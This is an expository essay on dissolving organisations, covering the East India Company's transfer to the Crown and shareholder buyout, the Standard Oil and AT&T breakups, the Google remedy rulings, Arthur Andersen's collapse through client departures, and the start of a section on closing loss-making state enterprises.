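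Parliament had promised the soldiers the same pay, pensions and length of service, and they would still serve only within the same territory. But they had enlisted with the Company, and many argued that it couldn't hand them to another employer without their consent. They wanted either a discharge or a new bounty, the cash payment a recruit received on joining. The government turned them down, and in the spring of 1859 soldiers protested at Meerut and other stations, with some refusing to do their duty.

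The government then offered any man who objected a discharge and a free passage home, but still no bounty for those who stayed. About 10,000 men left, well over half of the Company's European force. The government had just fought a major rebellion and wanted more European troops in India, and the bounty might have kept many of these men. Parliament had negotiated with the shareholders for months in 1833, but it simply transferred the soldiers by statute, perhaps because it assumed that men whose terms of service hadn't changed would have no reason to object.

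### What stayed the same in India

When the Crown took over the government of India, little changed for most people who worked for the Company. Everyone who held a post under it in India kept that post under the Crown, with the same pension rights. The London staff became the staff of the Secretary of State, who could then reduce their numbers and compensate those he dismissed. Existing laws, orders and treaties stayed in force, and lawsuits against the Company continued against the Secretary of State.

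This continuity was possible because the directors had never run India day to day. A letter could take months to arrive, and Mill had told a parliamentary committee in 1852 that London could undo very few of the Indian government's acts. The directors mostly reviewed past decisions and laid down principles for future ones. Parliament replaced this reviewing body and left alone the administration in India, which would have been much harder to replace during a war.

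The debts survived too, and Parliament charged them to the revenues of India "alone", along with the Company's remaining dividend and the costs of the new system. Those costs included the Secretary of State's salary and £1,200 a year for each member of his council. Nearly two-thirds of Indian revenue came from land, so cultivators paid much of the bill for a change that British politicians had made.

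Indians had no vote on any of this, and no Indian sat on the Secretary of State's council until 1907. Hansard's *Adjourned debate second night* records one member arguing in the 1858 debates that England would govern Indians better than they could govern themselves. The rebels of 1857 resisted the Company most forcefully, and as a result Britain ruled them more directly. The general rising that Mill feared didn't happen. He may have been wrong about the danger, or the Queen may have reduced it by promising in her proclamation not to interfere with her subjects' religions.

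### Why did it succeed in 1858?

The rebellion is the obvious explanation. Ministers had praised the system in 1852, and Parliament had renewed it in 1853 with the divided responsibility that Palmerston complained of five years later. In its report of the first vote, in February 1858, the London weekly *The Leader* observed that most MPs were fairly indifferent to India but that the mutiny had sharpened their interest. Without the rebellion, the Company might well have kept governing until its stock came up for redemption in 1874, and perhaps longer.

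Another explanation is that the Company had little power left to lose. Muhammad Ansar Ali argues that the change "was not difficult" because power had been moving slowly from the Company to Parliament since the 1770s. Ali's *India Act, 1858* describes the Company as a shadow of its former self by 1853. Ministers already had an experienced department supervising India. The Company had no trade to wind up, and its owners' dividend didn't depend on who governed.

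The failure of Fox's bill in 1783 gives some support to this second view. The Company was in trouble then too, with heavy debts and a reputation for misrule, but it still had its monopolies and almost all its patronage. It helped defeat the bill and bring down a government. In 1858 it produced an excellent petition, but the transfer still became law less than six months after Palmerston introduced his first bill. The comparison is rough, because Fox also had the king against him.

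The rebellion led Parliament to act in 1858, and the earlier Acts allowed it to act so quickly. In Carpenter and Lewis's model, the rebellion was an enormous loss, and eighty years of supervision and the settlement with the owners had made the Company easier to close. If the Company had still run the China trade in 1857, it would have been much harder to remove, because Parliament would have had to settle with its shareholders and build a new ministry during the war.

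Parliament took supervision, trade and patronage away from the Company for separate reasons over several generations, and in 1833 and 1853 it chose to keep the Company in government. The sequence as a whole was therefore not a plan, but the stages made abolition easier whether or not anyone intended them to.

### Paying off the shareholders

After 1858 the Company existed mainly to pay its dividend. Parliament had let it shrink to six directors and stop holding quarterly meetings, and the Secretary of State could cover its office expenses out of Indian revenue. The owners kept their right to demand early redemption but had little reason to use it. They would receive £200 for each £100 of stock, which would earn £8 a year if invested at 4%, while the dividend on the stock was £10 10s.

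They did defend the Security Fund. In 1860 the government proposed to put it under the Secretary of State's control, and Mr. Vansittart, the MP and stockholder who had recalled the terms of 1833, threatened to force a vote. The minister dropped the clause at once. Vansittart said the fund had grown "so rapidly" that it already stood at £5,125,000, but it should have held about £6.5 million by then to reach £12 million on time.

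By 1873 the fund had reached only about £7.2 million, according to the British Library's *Returns from the National Debt Office of purchases and sales of stock*. It had earned about 3.3% a year but needed 4.6%. The directors had been right in 1833 to say that £2 million was too little. Even the £3 million they asked for would have grown to only about £11 million at 3.3%.

India had to cover the shortfall. In April 1873 Grant Duff, a junior minister for India, told the Commons that the fund would supply about £7.5 million by the time of redemption and that the government would borrow the other £4.5 million at 4%. According to Hansard, the interest would be £180,000 a year and the £630,000 dividend would end, saving Indian revenues £450,000 a year. The borrowing was part of an £8 million loan. Henry Fawcett, another MP, objected that the loan bill didn't say what the money was for, but he lost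 by 88 votes to 46.

The Company still resisted in 1873. Its shareholders complained about losing the Security Fund before they were paid, and the government accepted an amendment that met most of the objection. The Company also petitioned the House of Lords for a hearing. The Duke of Argyll, the Secretary of State for India, replied that everyone had known the date of redemption for forty years and that there was no point in preserving a body that was now "the shadow of a shade". He was still willing to send the bill to a committee, according to Hansard.

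The UK Parliament's *East India Stock Dividend Redemption Act 1873* stopped the dividend on April 30, 1874. Instead of cash, shareholders could take new Indian government stock paying 4%, and so many did that the government turned late applicants away. When the Company ceased to exist on June 1, 1874, Indian taxpayers were still paying interest on the money Britain had borrowed to buy out the Company's shareholders.

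## Splitting a company without changing its owners: Standard Oil

American judges broke up Standard Oil in 1911 without paying its shareholders, whereas Parliament had bought out the East India Company's. Standard Oil's shareholders still owned the same refineries, pipelines and tank cars after the breakup. In 1892, Ohio's supreme court had already ruled against the way they held the business together, and they had regrouped in another state.

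### How the business survived Ohio's ruling

John D. Rockefeller founded the Standard Oil Company in Cleveland, Ohio, in 1870. Within about ten years he and his partners controlled most American oil refining through dozens of companies in several states. In 1882 they tied these companies together with a *trust*. The owners of forty companies handed their shares to nine trustees and received certificates in return. The trustees voted the shares, chose each company's directors, who could include themselves, and pooled the profits for the certificate holders. According to the Ohio Supreme Court's *State v. Standard Oil Co.*, the trustees held all but seven of the Ohio company's 35,000 shares, and its directors held those seven.

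Ohio's attorney general, David Watson, sued the Ohio company after investigators made the trust agreement public. Marcus Hanna, a wealthy Cleveland businessman, and others tried to talk him out of it, according to The Observatory's *The Breaking Up of the Trust*, a chapter from the journalist Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil. The company's lawyers argued that it had done nothing wrong because only its shareholders had signed the agreement, as individuals. The judges rejected this argument, calling a corporation's separate legal identity a useful fiction that courts could ignore when people used it to hide what they were doing.

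The remedy was much weaker than the reasoning. The state had asked the judges to dissolve the company by revoking its charter. But an Ohio statute gave the state only five years to bring such a suit, and the trust agreement was older than that. The judges therefore let the company survive but forbade it to carry out the agreement, so it could no longer pay dividends to the trustees or let them vote.

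The US Supreme Court's *Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey v. U.S.* (1911) describes what followed and accepts most of the federal government's account. The trustees controlled 84 companies and pretended to dissolve the trust by transferring their shares in 64 of them to the other 20. The trustees, their families and their associates owned nearly all of those 20, so they still controlled all 84. In 1897 Ohio's attorney general went back to court and argued that the trust had never really ended.

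The owners then moved the business into a *holding company*, a company that exists mainly to own shares in others. In January 1899 they rewrote the charter of one of their companies, Standard Oil of New Jersey, so that it could buy and vote shares in other companies. They raised its capital from $10 million to $110 million, and it swapped about $97 million of its shares for those of the other companies. The business now had directors instead of trustees, and its owners held shares instead of certificates, but Rockefeller's circle still ran it.

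Ohio couldn't stop this because it had power only over the charters it had granted. The trust was a group of people with an office in New York, and many of its refineries and pipelines belonged to companies from other states. Even if the judges had taken away the Ohio company's charter, the owners could probably have sold its plants to a sister company in any state that allowed what Ohio had banned, and carried on.

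### The federal decree

A federal court could reach the business wherever it moved within the country. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans monopolizing trade between the states. On November 15, 1906, the Justice Department sued under it, naming the New Jersey company, about seventy other companies and partnerships, and seven individuals, including Rockefeller. The record ran to about 12,000 pages. A circuit court ruled for the government in November 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld most of its decree on May 15, 1911.

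Chief Justice Edward White explained that banning future misconduct would be enough in most cases. But in this case, the New Jersey company's control of the other companies itself kept the monopoly going, so the judges also had to end that control.

In *United States v. Standard Oil Co. of New Jersey*, the US Circuit Court for the Eastern District of Missouri issued a decree only a few pages long. It barred the New Jersey company from voting its shares in the subsidiaries or influencing them in any other way, and barred the subsidiaries from paying it dividends. This made the shares almost useless to the parent. The court then allowed the parent to distribute them to its own shareholders in proportion to what each one owned.

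They also tried to prevent a repeat of what had happened after the Ohio ruling. They barred the defendants from rebuilding the monopoly by putting the companies under new trustees, by moving one company's plants to another that might compete with it, or by issuing certificates that bundled shares in several of them.

The Supreme Court changed two parts of the decree. The circuit judges had banned the group from interstate trade until the split was complete. The Court removed the ban because cutting off so much of the country's oil could seriously harm the public. It also extended the deadline from 30 days to at least six months.

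Standard's lawyers objected that the companies would still need one another. One subsidiary, Union Tank Line, owned nearly all the group's railway tank cars, and different companies would own different parts of the pipeline network. White replied that the companies could still make normal, lawful contracts. Justice John Harlan agreed that the combination was illegal but thought White's wording was dangerous. He feared the companies would take it as permission to restrain trade together, as long as they did so within reason.

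No company had to close. The judges dissolved the combination, and the New Jersey company carried on as one of 34 separate companies.

### What the shareholders kept

Suppose a shareholder owned 25% of the New Jersey company. This was about Rockefeller's own stake, according to SlashGear's *What Happened To Standard Oil, The Once-Largest Oil Company In The World*. The shareholder's stake in each subsidiary after the split was:

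new stake = stake in the parent × parent's stake in the subsidiary

The parent owned all of Standard Oil of New York, but only 55.5% of the Chesebrough Manufacturing Company, which made Vaseline:

Standard Oil of New York: 25% × 100% = 25%

Chesebrough: 25% × 55.5% ≈ 13.9%

The parent owned more than 99% of the shares in most of its subsidiaries, including Standard Oil of New York. The shareholder therefore ended up with about 25% of nearly every subsidiary and kept 25% of the parent.

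Control hardly changed at first either. Before the split, shareholders with a majority of the parent could elect its board, which chose the directors of every subsidiary. Afterwards the same shareholders could elect the directors of nearly every company themselves, if they voted together. The exceptions were the few companies like Chesebrough, which a group with 52% of the parent had controlled through the parent's shares. After the split, that group held only about 29% of Chesebrough.

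The split did allow the companies to become more independent of each other over time. A shareholder could now sell one company's shares and keep the rest, which had been impossible when a single parent company owned them all. Each company's managers also no longer took orders from a head office.

### Why did Rockefeller get richer?

If investors had expected the case to destroy Standard Oil's monopoly profits, its shares should have fallen when the government won. Economists test for this by looking for an *abnormal return*, the part of a share's return that general market movements don't explain. *Titan Agonistes* (Reksulak, Shughart and colleagues, 2004) found no statistically significant abnormal returns around the main events of the case and concluded that investors expected the remedy to fail.

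That is plausible, since investors could see that the same people would own everything. But investors might also have expected the companies to lose some monopoly profit and gain about as much from better management. The test may have missed a moderate effect too, because Rockefeller had kept the shares off the New York Stock Exchange and published no annual reports.

Rockefeller's fortune then grew from about $300 million at the time of the ruling to more than $900 million by the end of 1913. A 2025 Cato Institute article by one of the study's co-authors reviews the possible reasons. Demand for gasoline was growing fast as Americans bought cars, and gasoline sales had overtaken kerosene sales in 1910. Public trading in the new companies' shares may have revealed value that Standard's secrecy had hidden. The ruling also ended years of uncertainty about what the courts would do.

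The 2004 study found no support for these explanations, and according to the article, the source of the gains still needs more research. If the shares didn't jump on news of the ruling, though, most of the increase probably came from things investors learned later. It would then be a mistake to say the breakup itself tripled Rockefeller's fortune. The increase shows that the ruling failed as a punishment, although White had said punishment wasn't its purpose.

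### Did the split achieve anything?

Critics argue that competition was already weakening Standard Oil. The company had as much as 90% of American refining capacity in the late nineteenth century, but its share of the refining market was below 70% by 1911. Drillers had found huge new oil fields in Texas, where Texaco and Gulf developed, and Royal Dutch Shell entered the American market after Congress repealed a tariff in 1909. Standard Oil's share might well have kept falling without the lawsuit.

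Customers got no obvious early benefit from the split. According to the Cato Institute article, gasoline prices rose 79%, from 9.5 cents a gallon in October 1911 to 17 cents in January 1913. Growing demand could explain all of the increase, and nobody knows what the price would have been if Standard had stayed whole.

Competition among the new companies probably started slowly. Standard had divided the country into districts and given each one to a single subsidiary, so the marketing companies started out in separate territories with the same owners. Many of the other companies did only one job. The decree lists eight businesses with "pipe line" in their names, along with Union Tank Line, and these had more reason to work with the refiners than to compete with them. The big regional companies could expand into each other's territories, and the largest eventually opened their own branded gasoline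 stations.

Some of the companies later merged again. Standard Oil of New Jersey became Exxon and merged in 1999 with Mobil, formerly Standard Oil of New York. Chevron comes from the Standard Oil companies in California and Kentucky. These mergers are weaker evidence against the breakup than they look, because Exxon and Mobil had been separate for 88 years and the company they formed had large rivals all over the world. Khan (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Standard Oil?*, complains that politicians still use the breakup to threaten successful firms.

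Defenders of the ruling can point out that a company with nearly 70% of a market is still dominant. The Supreme Court justices thought Standard's control had grown since 1899, even though some companies had left the group. They considered its pipelines and sales districts as well as its refineries. A rival refinery in Texas would not have helped a customer in Ohio much if Standard controlled how oil got there.

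The best evidence for the defenders is in the Cato Institute article, which otherwise criticizes the ruling. In 1909 William Burton, a chemist at Standard Oil of Indiana, began work on *thermal cracking*, which uses high heat to get more than twice as much gasoline from a barrel of crude oil. Executives at the New Jersey headquarters thought it "foolhardy" to build the process at full scale. The Indiana company went ahead once it was independent. The other successors copied the process, and even Standard's competitors could license the patents.

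The owners were the same before and after the split, so a change of owners can't explain the different decision. The managers in Indiana no longer needed permission from headquarters. This is only one invention, and executives at headquarters might have changed their minds as gasoline prices rose. But the split probably did more by letting the separate companies make their own decisions than by taking anything away from Rockefeller.

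### AT&T and a division by function

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, settled a federal antitrust case in 1982 and split up at the start of 1984. It gave up its local telephone companies and kept its long-distance service, equipment factories and research laboratory. The split addressed the complaint against the company. A long-distance company that also owns the local lines can make it hard for rival long-distance services to reach customers, but a local company with no long-distance business has less reason to do so.

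AT&T's shareholders also received shares in the new local companies in proportion to their holdings, but none of them owned anything close to Rockefeller's quarter of Standard Oil. The same method that let a small group keep control of Standard Oil's successors therefore left ownership of AT&T's local companies spread among a huge number of small investors. AT&T also had nearly two years to prepare, whereas the Supreme Court had thought six months might be enough for Standard Oil.

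The effect on innovation was mostly good. *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) found that telecommunications patenting by American inventors rose by 19% after the breakup. Companies with no connection to AT&T drove the increase. AT&T's successors patented less but produced no fewer top inventions. These results fit the government's claim that AT&T had been shutting competitors out, though patent counts are only a rough measure of useful invention.

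### The requests to split Google

American judges have recently been much less willing to break up companies. In 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, but in September 2025 he refused the Justice Department's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser. On September 2, 2026, Judge Leonie Brinkema refused to break up Google's advertising business (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026).

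The advertising case concerned AdX, an exchange that auctions advertising space on websites, and DFP, the software publishers use to manage that space. Brinkema had ruled in 2025 that Google illegally tied the two together. The Justice Department and 17 states wanted Google to sell both.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) summarizes Brinkema's reasons and criticizes most of them. The judge thought a breakup would be too complex, and that making Google's products work with those of its rivals would achieve the same thing. She faulted the government for not having a buyer ready, although interested companies had testified they couldn't commit before inspecting the business. She also thought AI might disrupt this part of the advertising market anyway. Critics of the Standard Oil ruling make a similar argument when they say new competitors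 had already weakened that monopoly.

Brinkema ordered Google to connect AdX and DFP to competing products, share data with rivals and stop favoring its own exchange when it places bids for advertisers. A monitor and a technical committee will check that Google complies. The rules last six years, not the fifteen the government wanted. The Department of Justice (2026) called the order "substantial relief" but said it was still considering its options.

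Some scholars prefer conduct rules like these to breakups. Lamoreaux argues in *The Problem of Bigness* that regulating how large firms behave avoids penalizing those that grew powerful through innovation. Such rules work only if someone can tell when the company breaks them, and the government's lawyers had warned Brinkema that Google could manipulate its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". The European Commission had said that only a sale of part of Google's services would fix the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

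Neither American case is over. Google has appealed in the advertising case (Law360, *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*). Both sides have appealed in the search case and asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, 2026 (Law360, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The government objects, among other things, that Mehta let Google keep sharing its search advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026). So far, federal enforcers have failed in all three of their attempts to break up major technology companies (Law360, *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*). Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

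The difference between 1911 and 2026 is partly practical. Standard Oil was already a collection of companies with their own charters, directors and plants, so the judges could separate them by having the parent distribute its shares in them. Google's exchange and publisher software sit inside one company, and engineers would have to separate them while both kept running. Google told the court that the exchange technology handles 55 million requests a second. White had a similar worry about oil supplies, but he could address it by dropping the ban on trade and allowing more time.

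The lack of a buyer is less of an obstacle than Brinkema suggested. Once Google's engineers had separated the advertising business, Google's parent company, Alphabet, could have given shares in that business to Alphabet's shareholders, as Standard Oil did with its subsidiaries. But the same people would then have owned both companies.

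## Collapse when clients leave: Arthur Andersen

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed without a legislature abolishing it or a court ordering it to break up. Prosecutors charged it with a crime in March 2002, its clients left over the next few months, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court threw out its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

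US companies that sell shares to the public must hire an outside accounting firm to check their accounts each year and give an opinion on them. In 2001 Andersen was the country's fourth-largest accounting firm, with more than $9 billion in global revenue and about 28,000 US employees. It audited about 2,400 US public companies, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress.

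### From Enron's loss to Andersen's conviction

Enron, a Houston company and major Andersen client, announced a quarterly loss of $618 million on October 16, 2001. The next day the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, told Enron that it had opened an inquiry. According to *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003), the Andersen auditors who worked on Enron began shredding documents on a huge scale on October 23. They were ordered to stop on November 9, the day after Andersen received an SEC subpoena. Andersen publicly disclosed the shredding on January 10, 2002.

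Andersen's leaders blamed a few employees in Houston and tried to negotiate. They wanted a *deferred prosecution agreement*, in which prosecutors postpone a case and drop it if the company meets certain conditions, such as accepting an outside monitor. The Justice Department insisted that Andersen admit wrongdoing as a firm, and Andersen refused. Another obstacle was that SEC rules would bar Andersen from auditing public companies after a felony conviction unless the SEC made an exception, which it did not promise to do.

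Prosecutors had some reason to doubt that a settlement would change the firm. Andersen had already entered a deferred prosecution agreement in 1996, over its work for a bankrupt property company. In June 2001 it paid $7 million to settle SEC fraud charges over its audits of Waste Management, and a court order barred it from breaking securities law again. By then it had promoted one of the partners the SEC suspended in that case. His new job included limiting the firm's exposure to lawsuits, and he devised the document retention and destruction policy that became central to the Enron case.

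The obstruction of justice charge against Andersen became public on March 14, 2002. Andersen bought full-page newspaper advertisements attacking it and set up a web page to help staff write to members of Congress. Hundreds of employees demonstrated outside the courthouse, many in Andersen T-shirts. A jury convicted the firm on June 15 after a six-week trial. When Andersen closed its public audit practice at the end of August, fewer than 3,000 of its American staff remained, mainly to collect debts, cancel leases and defend lawsuits.

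Blouin, Grein and Rountree (2007), in *An Analysis of Forced Auditor Change*, give the dates on which 407 of Andersen's public clients changed auditors.

| Event | Date | Clients gone, out of 407 |
|---|---|---|
| Andersen discloses the shredding | January 10, 2002 | 0 |
| Indictment becomes public | March 14, 2002 | 5 |
| Jury convicts Andersen | June 15, 2002 | 287 |
| Andersen stops auditing public companies | August 31, 2002 | 407 |

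The sample leaves out clients of the New York, Chicago and Houston offices, so it may miss some early departures. Large clients including Delta Air Lines, FedEx and Merck left before the charge became public.

### How a run works

A company deciding whether to keep its auditor has to consider what the auditor's other clients will do. If many of them leave, the firm may be unable to pay its partners, who will then take jobs elsewhere, possibly in the middle of the company's audit. A company that waits too long may also have to look for a new auditor at the same time as hundreds of others. Each departure therefore gives the remaining clients another reason to leave, much as withdrawals from a shaky bank encourage other depositors to withdraw.

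Sociologists describe this kind of process with a threshold model. Suppose a firm has ten clients, and each has a threshold, the share of all clients that must have left before it leaves too. The thresholds are:

0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%

The first client leaves whatever the others do. Now 10% of the clients have gone, which is enough for the second to leave. Then 20% have gone, so the third leaves, and so on until the firm has no clients.

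Now raise the second client's threshold from 10% to 20% and keep the others the same:

0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90%

The first client still leaves, so 10% have gone. But every remaining client has a threshold of at least 20%, so the run stops with nine clients still at the firm. The average threshold has risen only from 45% to 46%. Someone who interviewed both groups of clients beforehand would have found them almost identical, and could easily have failed to predict that only one firm would survive.

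Bad news can restart the run. Suppose prosecutors charge the second firm, and this lowers every client's threshold by ten points. The second and third clients now need only 10% of clients to have left, so they leave at once. With 30% gone, the fourth and fifth clients leave, and the rest soon follow.

An auditor is unusually exposed to this sort of run. Investors can't easily check an audit, so much of its value depends on their trust in the firm that signed it. The firm also needs legal permission to sign. Even clients that believed Andersen was innocent had to worry that a jury might convict the firm, which could then lose its permission to audit them.

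The dates of the departures fit the threshold model, but they don't prove that clients were reacting to one another, because the charge threatened all of them at once and each could have decided to leave on its own. The evidence that clients watched what Andersen's staff were doing is better. In May 2002 Casella Waste Systems chose KPMG, another large accounting firm, because it expected its audit team from Andersen's Boston office to move there. The team didn't, and on June 13 Casella dropped KPMG and hired PricewaterhouseCoopers, which ended up with the Boston office.

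Clients also seem to have differed in how soon they were willing to leave. Blouin and colleagues cite earlier research finding that larger companies dismissed Andersen sooner, perhaps because they had more to lose from the association. In the model, these companies would have low thresholds. That would make a run more likely, since an auditor's biggest clients bring in much of its revenue and other companies notice when they leave.

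### Did investors stop trusting Andersen?

If the shredding had destroyed Andersen's reputation, investors should have become more suspicious of every company it audited, and those companies' shares should have fallen. They did fall after the news of January 10, and the shares of the Houston office's clients fell the most. Because that office had audited Enron, this looks like good evidence of lost trust.

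Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008), in *The market reaction to Arthur Andersen's role in the Enron scandal*, offer a different explanation for the worse returns of Andersen's clients. Oil prices dropped sharply at about the same time, and Andersen's clients were in a different mix of industries from its large rivals' clients. They found that these two facts together accounted for the worse returns, including those of clients in Houston. They also found little support, in two other Enron-related events, for the idea that investors were punishing companies for having Andersen as their auditor.

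*Auditor Reputation, Auditor Independence, and the Stock-Market Impact of Andersen's Indictment* (Krishnamurthy, Zhou and Zhou, 2006) provides a separate test by studying clients' share prices around the March 14 indictment. Blouin and colleagues list it among several studies that found a negative reaction as Andersen collapsed, which they attribute to investors thinking less of its audits. But shares could also have fallen because investors expected clients to face the cost and disruption of finding a new auditor.

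Clients seem to have left more because of the threat to Andersen's right to audit than because of the shredding itself. Only five of the 407 clients left in the nine weeks between the disclosure of the shredding and the indictment, and 282 left in the three months after that. Part of the delay was probably practical, since many companies were in the middle of their 2001 audits. Still, if disgust at the shredding had been enough to make clients leave, more should have left by mid-March.

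Brickey argues that Andersen's own failings, not the government, brought it down. Even without an indictment, the firm was preparing to lose up to a quarter of its US revenue, and it faced many lawsuits over earlier audits. In early March, a partner at one rival said at least fifty Andersen clients had approached him about switching. A firm that loses a quarter of its revenue might survive as a smaller firm, but the first clients to leave can also prompt the rest to follow, so it is hard to be certain whether Andersen's failings or the government caused its collapse.

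### Where the auditors and clients went

Deloitte & Touche and Ernst & Young both ended merger talks with Andersen in March 2002 because they worried about its legal liabilities. Rival firms instead took over many of its offices city by city. KPMG got Philadelphia, for example. The auditors and their clients moved to other firms, while the lawsuits stayed with the old partnership. This was a clear case of succession, but nobody had planned it, whereas large banks now have to plan for their own failure.

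Blouin and colleagues used these office deals to work out which clients had stayed with their old auditors. If KPMG took over the Philadelphia office, for example, they counted a client of that office as following its audit team if it hired KPMG and as breaking away if it hired Ernst & Young. By this measure, 226 of the 407 clients followed their team. GAO surveyed 34 former Andersen clients and found a similar split, with half moving to the firm their audit partner had joined.

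Switching auditors was less expensive for clients that followed their Andersen team to its new firm, because a team new to a company has to learn its business and accounting systems. GAO estimated that forcing a company to change auditors would add at least 17% to the cost of the first year's audit. Clients were more likely to follow their team if Andersen had been the leading auditor of their industry in their state, and so was harder to replace. Companies with aggressive accounting were also more likely to follow, perhaps because a new team might have questioned figures that the old one had approved.

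Companies that were harder for outsiders to monitor, such as those with sales spread over many regions or with reported earnings that gave investors less information, tended to leave their old audit team. Companies with a large outside shareholder also tended to leave, possibly because that shareholder wanted new auditors to examine the accounts.

Clients that broke away from their Andersen audit team did not clearly get better audits. Blouin and colleagues looked at *discretionary accruals*, the part of reported profit that depends on managers' judgment about when to record income and costs. Among companies with unusually high accruals in Andersen's last year, those that had left their team still had high accruals a year later, while those that had followed their team moved back toward normal. Accruals are only a rough measure of honest accounting, though, and one year is a short time.

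Accountancy Age's *The impact of another Andersen* describes a study finding that clients who stayed with an Andersen office after a rival bought it paid significantly higher fees. They may have been paying for the convenience. Where an office was too risky for anyone to buy, auditors competed for its clients with large discounts.

### Four large firms instead of five

The clients found new auditors quickly because four other firms could do the same work on the same scale. GAO tracked 1,085 public companies that left Andersen between October 2001 and December 2002, and 938 of them went to one of those four:

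| New auditor | Former Andersen clients |
|---|---|
| Ernst & Young | 286 |
| KPMG | 272 |
| Deloitte & Touche | 221 |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 159 |
| All other firms | 147 |

Smaller accounting firms were an alternative to Andersen mainly for its smaller clients. They picked up 29% of those with assets below $100 million, but just one of the 86 with assets above $5 billion. KPMG, the smallest of the big four, had about 12,500 staff in the United States in 2002, while Grant Thornton, the next-largest firm, had about 2,400.

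Economists often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares. In 2002 the four firms audited about 34%, 24%, 23% and 18% of all public company sales:

34² + 24² + 23² + 18² = 2,585

GAO's own figure, from unrounded shares, was 2,566. A market above 1,800 counted as highly concentrated, meaning that firms might be able to keep prices above the competitive level. A merger in 1998 had already pushed the market above 1,800 before Andersen fell.

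GAO found no evidence in 2003 that competition had suffered. Audit fees were rising, but new laws and more demanding clients could explain that. But large companies had few auditors to choose from, and 88% of those that answered GAO's survey said they wouldn't consider one outside the big four. GAO also couldn't establish whether the Justice Department had consulted its competition lawyers before charging Andersen.

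Five years later, 82% of large public companies told GAO that they had three or fewer auditors to choose from, according to Treasury & Risk's *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (2008). About 60% thought competition was insufficient. GAO's *Audits of Public Companies* (2008) nevertheless concluded that the concentration didn't call for immediate action. Andersen's closure had been manageable because its clients could turn to four other large firms, but if one of those firms failed, its clients would have only three.

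### What the Supreme Court's reversal changed

On May 31, 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The law made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade someone to destroy documents to keep them out of an official proceeding. According to Greenhouse's *Justices Reject Auditor Verdict in Enron Scandal*, the trial judge had let the jury convict without finding that Andersen knew it was doing wrong and without connecting the shredding to any particular proceeding. The justices did not decide whether Andersen was innocent, and prosecutors were free to try the firm again.

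By then Andersen had about 200 employees in the United States, finishing the paperwork to close it. One of its lawyers thought the ruling might help with the remaining lawsuits and insurance claims. But the ruling couldn't bring back the business, because the auditors worked for other firms and the clients had hired other auditors. The first client to return would have had to choose a firm with no audit staff and no other clients, and pay to switch auditors a second time.

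Andersen was as hard to bring back as a closed government agency, and much harder than an AI model whose weights someone has kept. The courts also could not have ruled in time to save it. Most of the clients in Blouin and colleagues' sample had left before the jury reached a verdict, let alone before the appeal.

### Prosecutors after Andersen

Prosecutors became more reluctant to take large companies to trial. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability* says that corporate defense lawyers encouraged this reluctance by repeating a simple story that the government charged Andersen and thousands of innocent people lost their jobs. In 2005 prosecutors made a deferred prosecution agreement with KPMG over illegal tax shelters. Convicting KPMG could have left large companies with only three major auditors.

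*Indicting Corporations Revisited* argues that prosecuting Andersen was a mistake, because a company can't go to jail and civil penalties can punish the part that misbehaved with much less harm to everyone else. It concludes that prosecutors should charge a company only when no civil penalty would be enough. Brickey's history of the firm is a good reply, at least in this case. Andersen had already been through civil penalties, a court order and a deferred prosecution agreement, and its staff still shredded the Enron files.

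Most companies survive a conviction. Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, looked for publicly traded companies that had failed because of a conviction between 2001 and 2010 and found none. According to an early account of his results, Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, 36 of the 51 convicted companies were still in business and listed on the same stock exchange, 11 had merged or been bought on good terms, and four had failed for reasons other than the conviction.

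These results show that the kinds of companies prosecutors choose to convict usually survive a conviction. They are weaker evidence about companies that prosecutors spared because a conviction might have destroyed them. Andersen isn't in the sample because it was a partnership with no publicly traded shares. Markoff accepts that some companies are at special risk, and he would keep deferred prosecution agreements for those whose core business a conviction would threaten. Auditors face that risk because they have almost nothing else to sell if they lose the right to audit, whereas a refinery convicted of polluting a river can still sell gasoline.

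Settlements also give regulators more choice. Alexander and Arlen (2018), in *Does Conviction Matter?*, point out that after a deferred prosecution agreement, many agencies can decide whether to exclude a company from the work they oversee. The SEC had some choice even in Andersen's case, because it could have waived its ban. If it had promised early to do so, some clients might have waited for the verdict, and a few clients waiting can be enough to stop a run.

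## Closing loss-making state enterprises in East Germany and China

Andersen could not survive without its clients' fees, but a state-owned factory can lose most of its customers and stay open for decades because the government covers its losses. Germany still closed thousands of such factories after it took over the East German economy in 1990, and China did the same from the late 1990s.

### Why states keep failing firms alive

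The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term *soft budget constraint* for a firm's expectation that the state will rescue it from losses. This expectation weakens the firm's reason to change. The economist Gérard Roland writes in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) that state firms in socialist economies never shut down over losses, so they barely responded to prices and kept demanding more supplies, which led to shortages throughout the economy.

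Weak or corrupt officials could cause this, but so can careful ones. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, show how a sensible lender can end up paying for a project that it should never have started. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and then needs another 100 before it can return 120. Over its whole life it loses 80:

120 − 100 − 100 = −80

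A state that could commit itself to refusing the second payment would never start the plant. But once the state has spent the first 100, it can't get that money back. It now has to compare only the remaining cost with the return:

120 − 100 = 20

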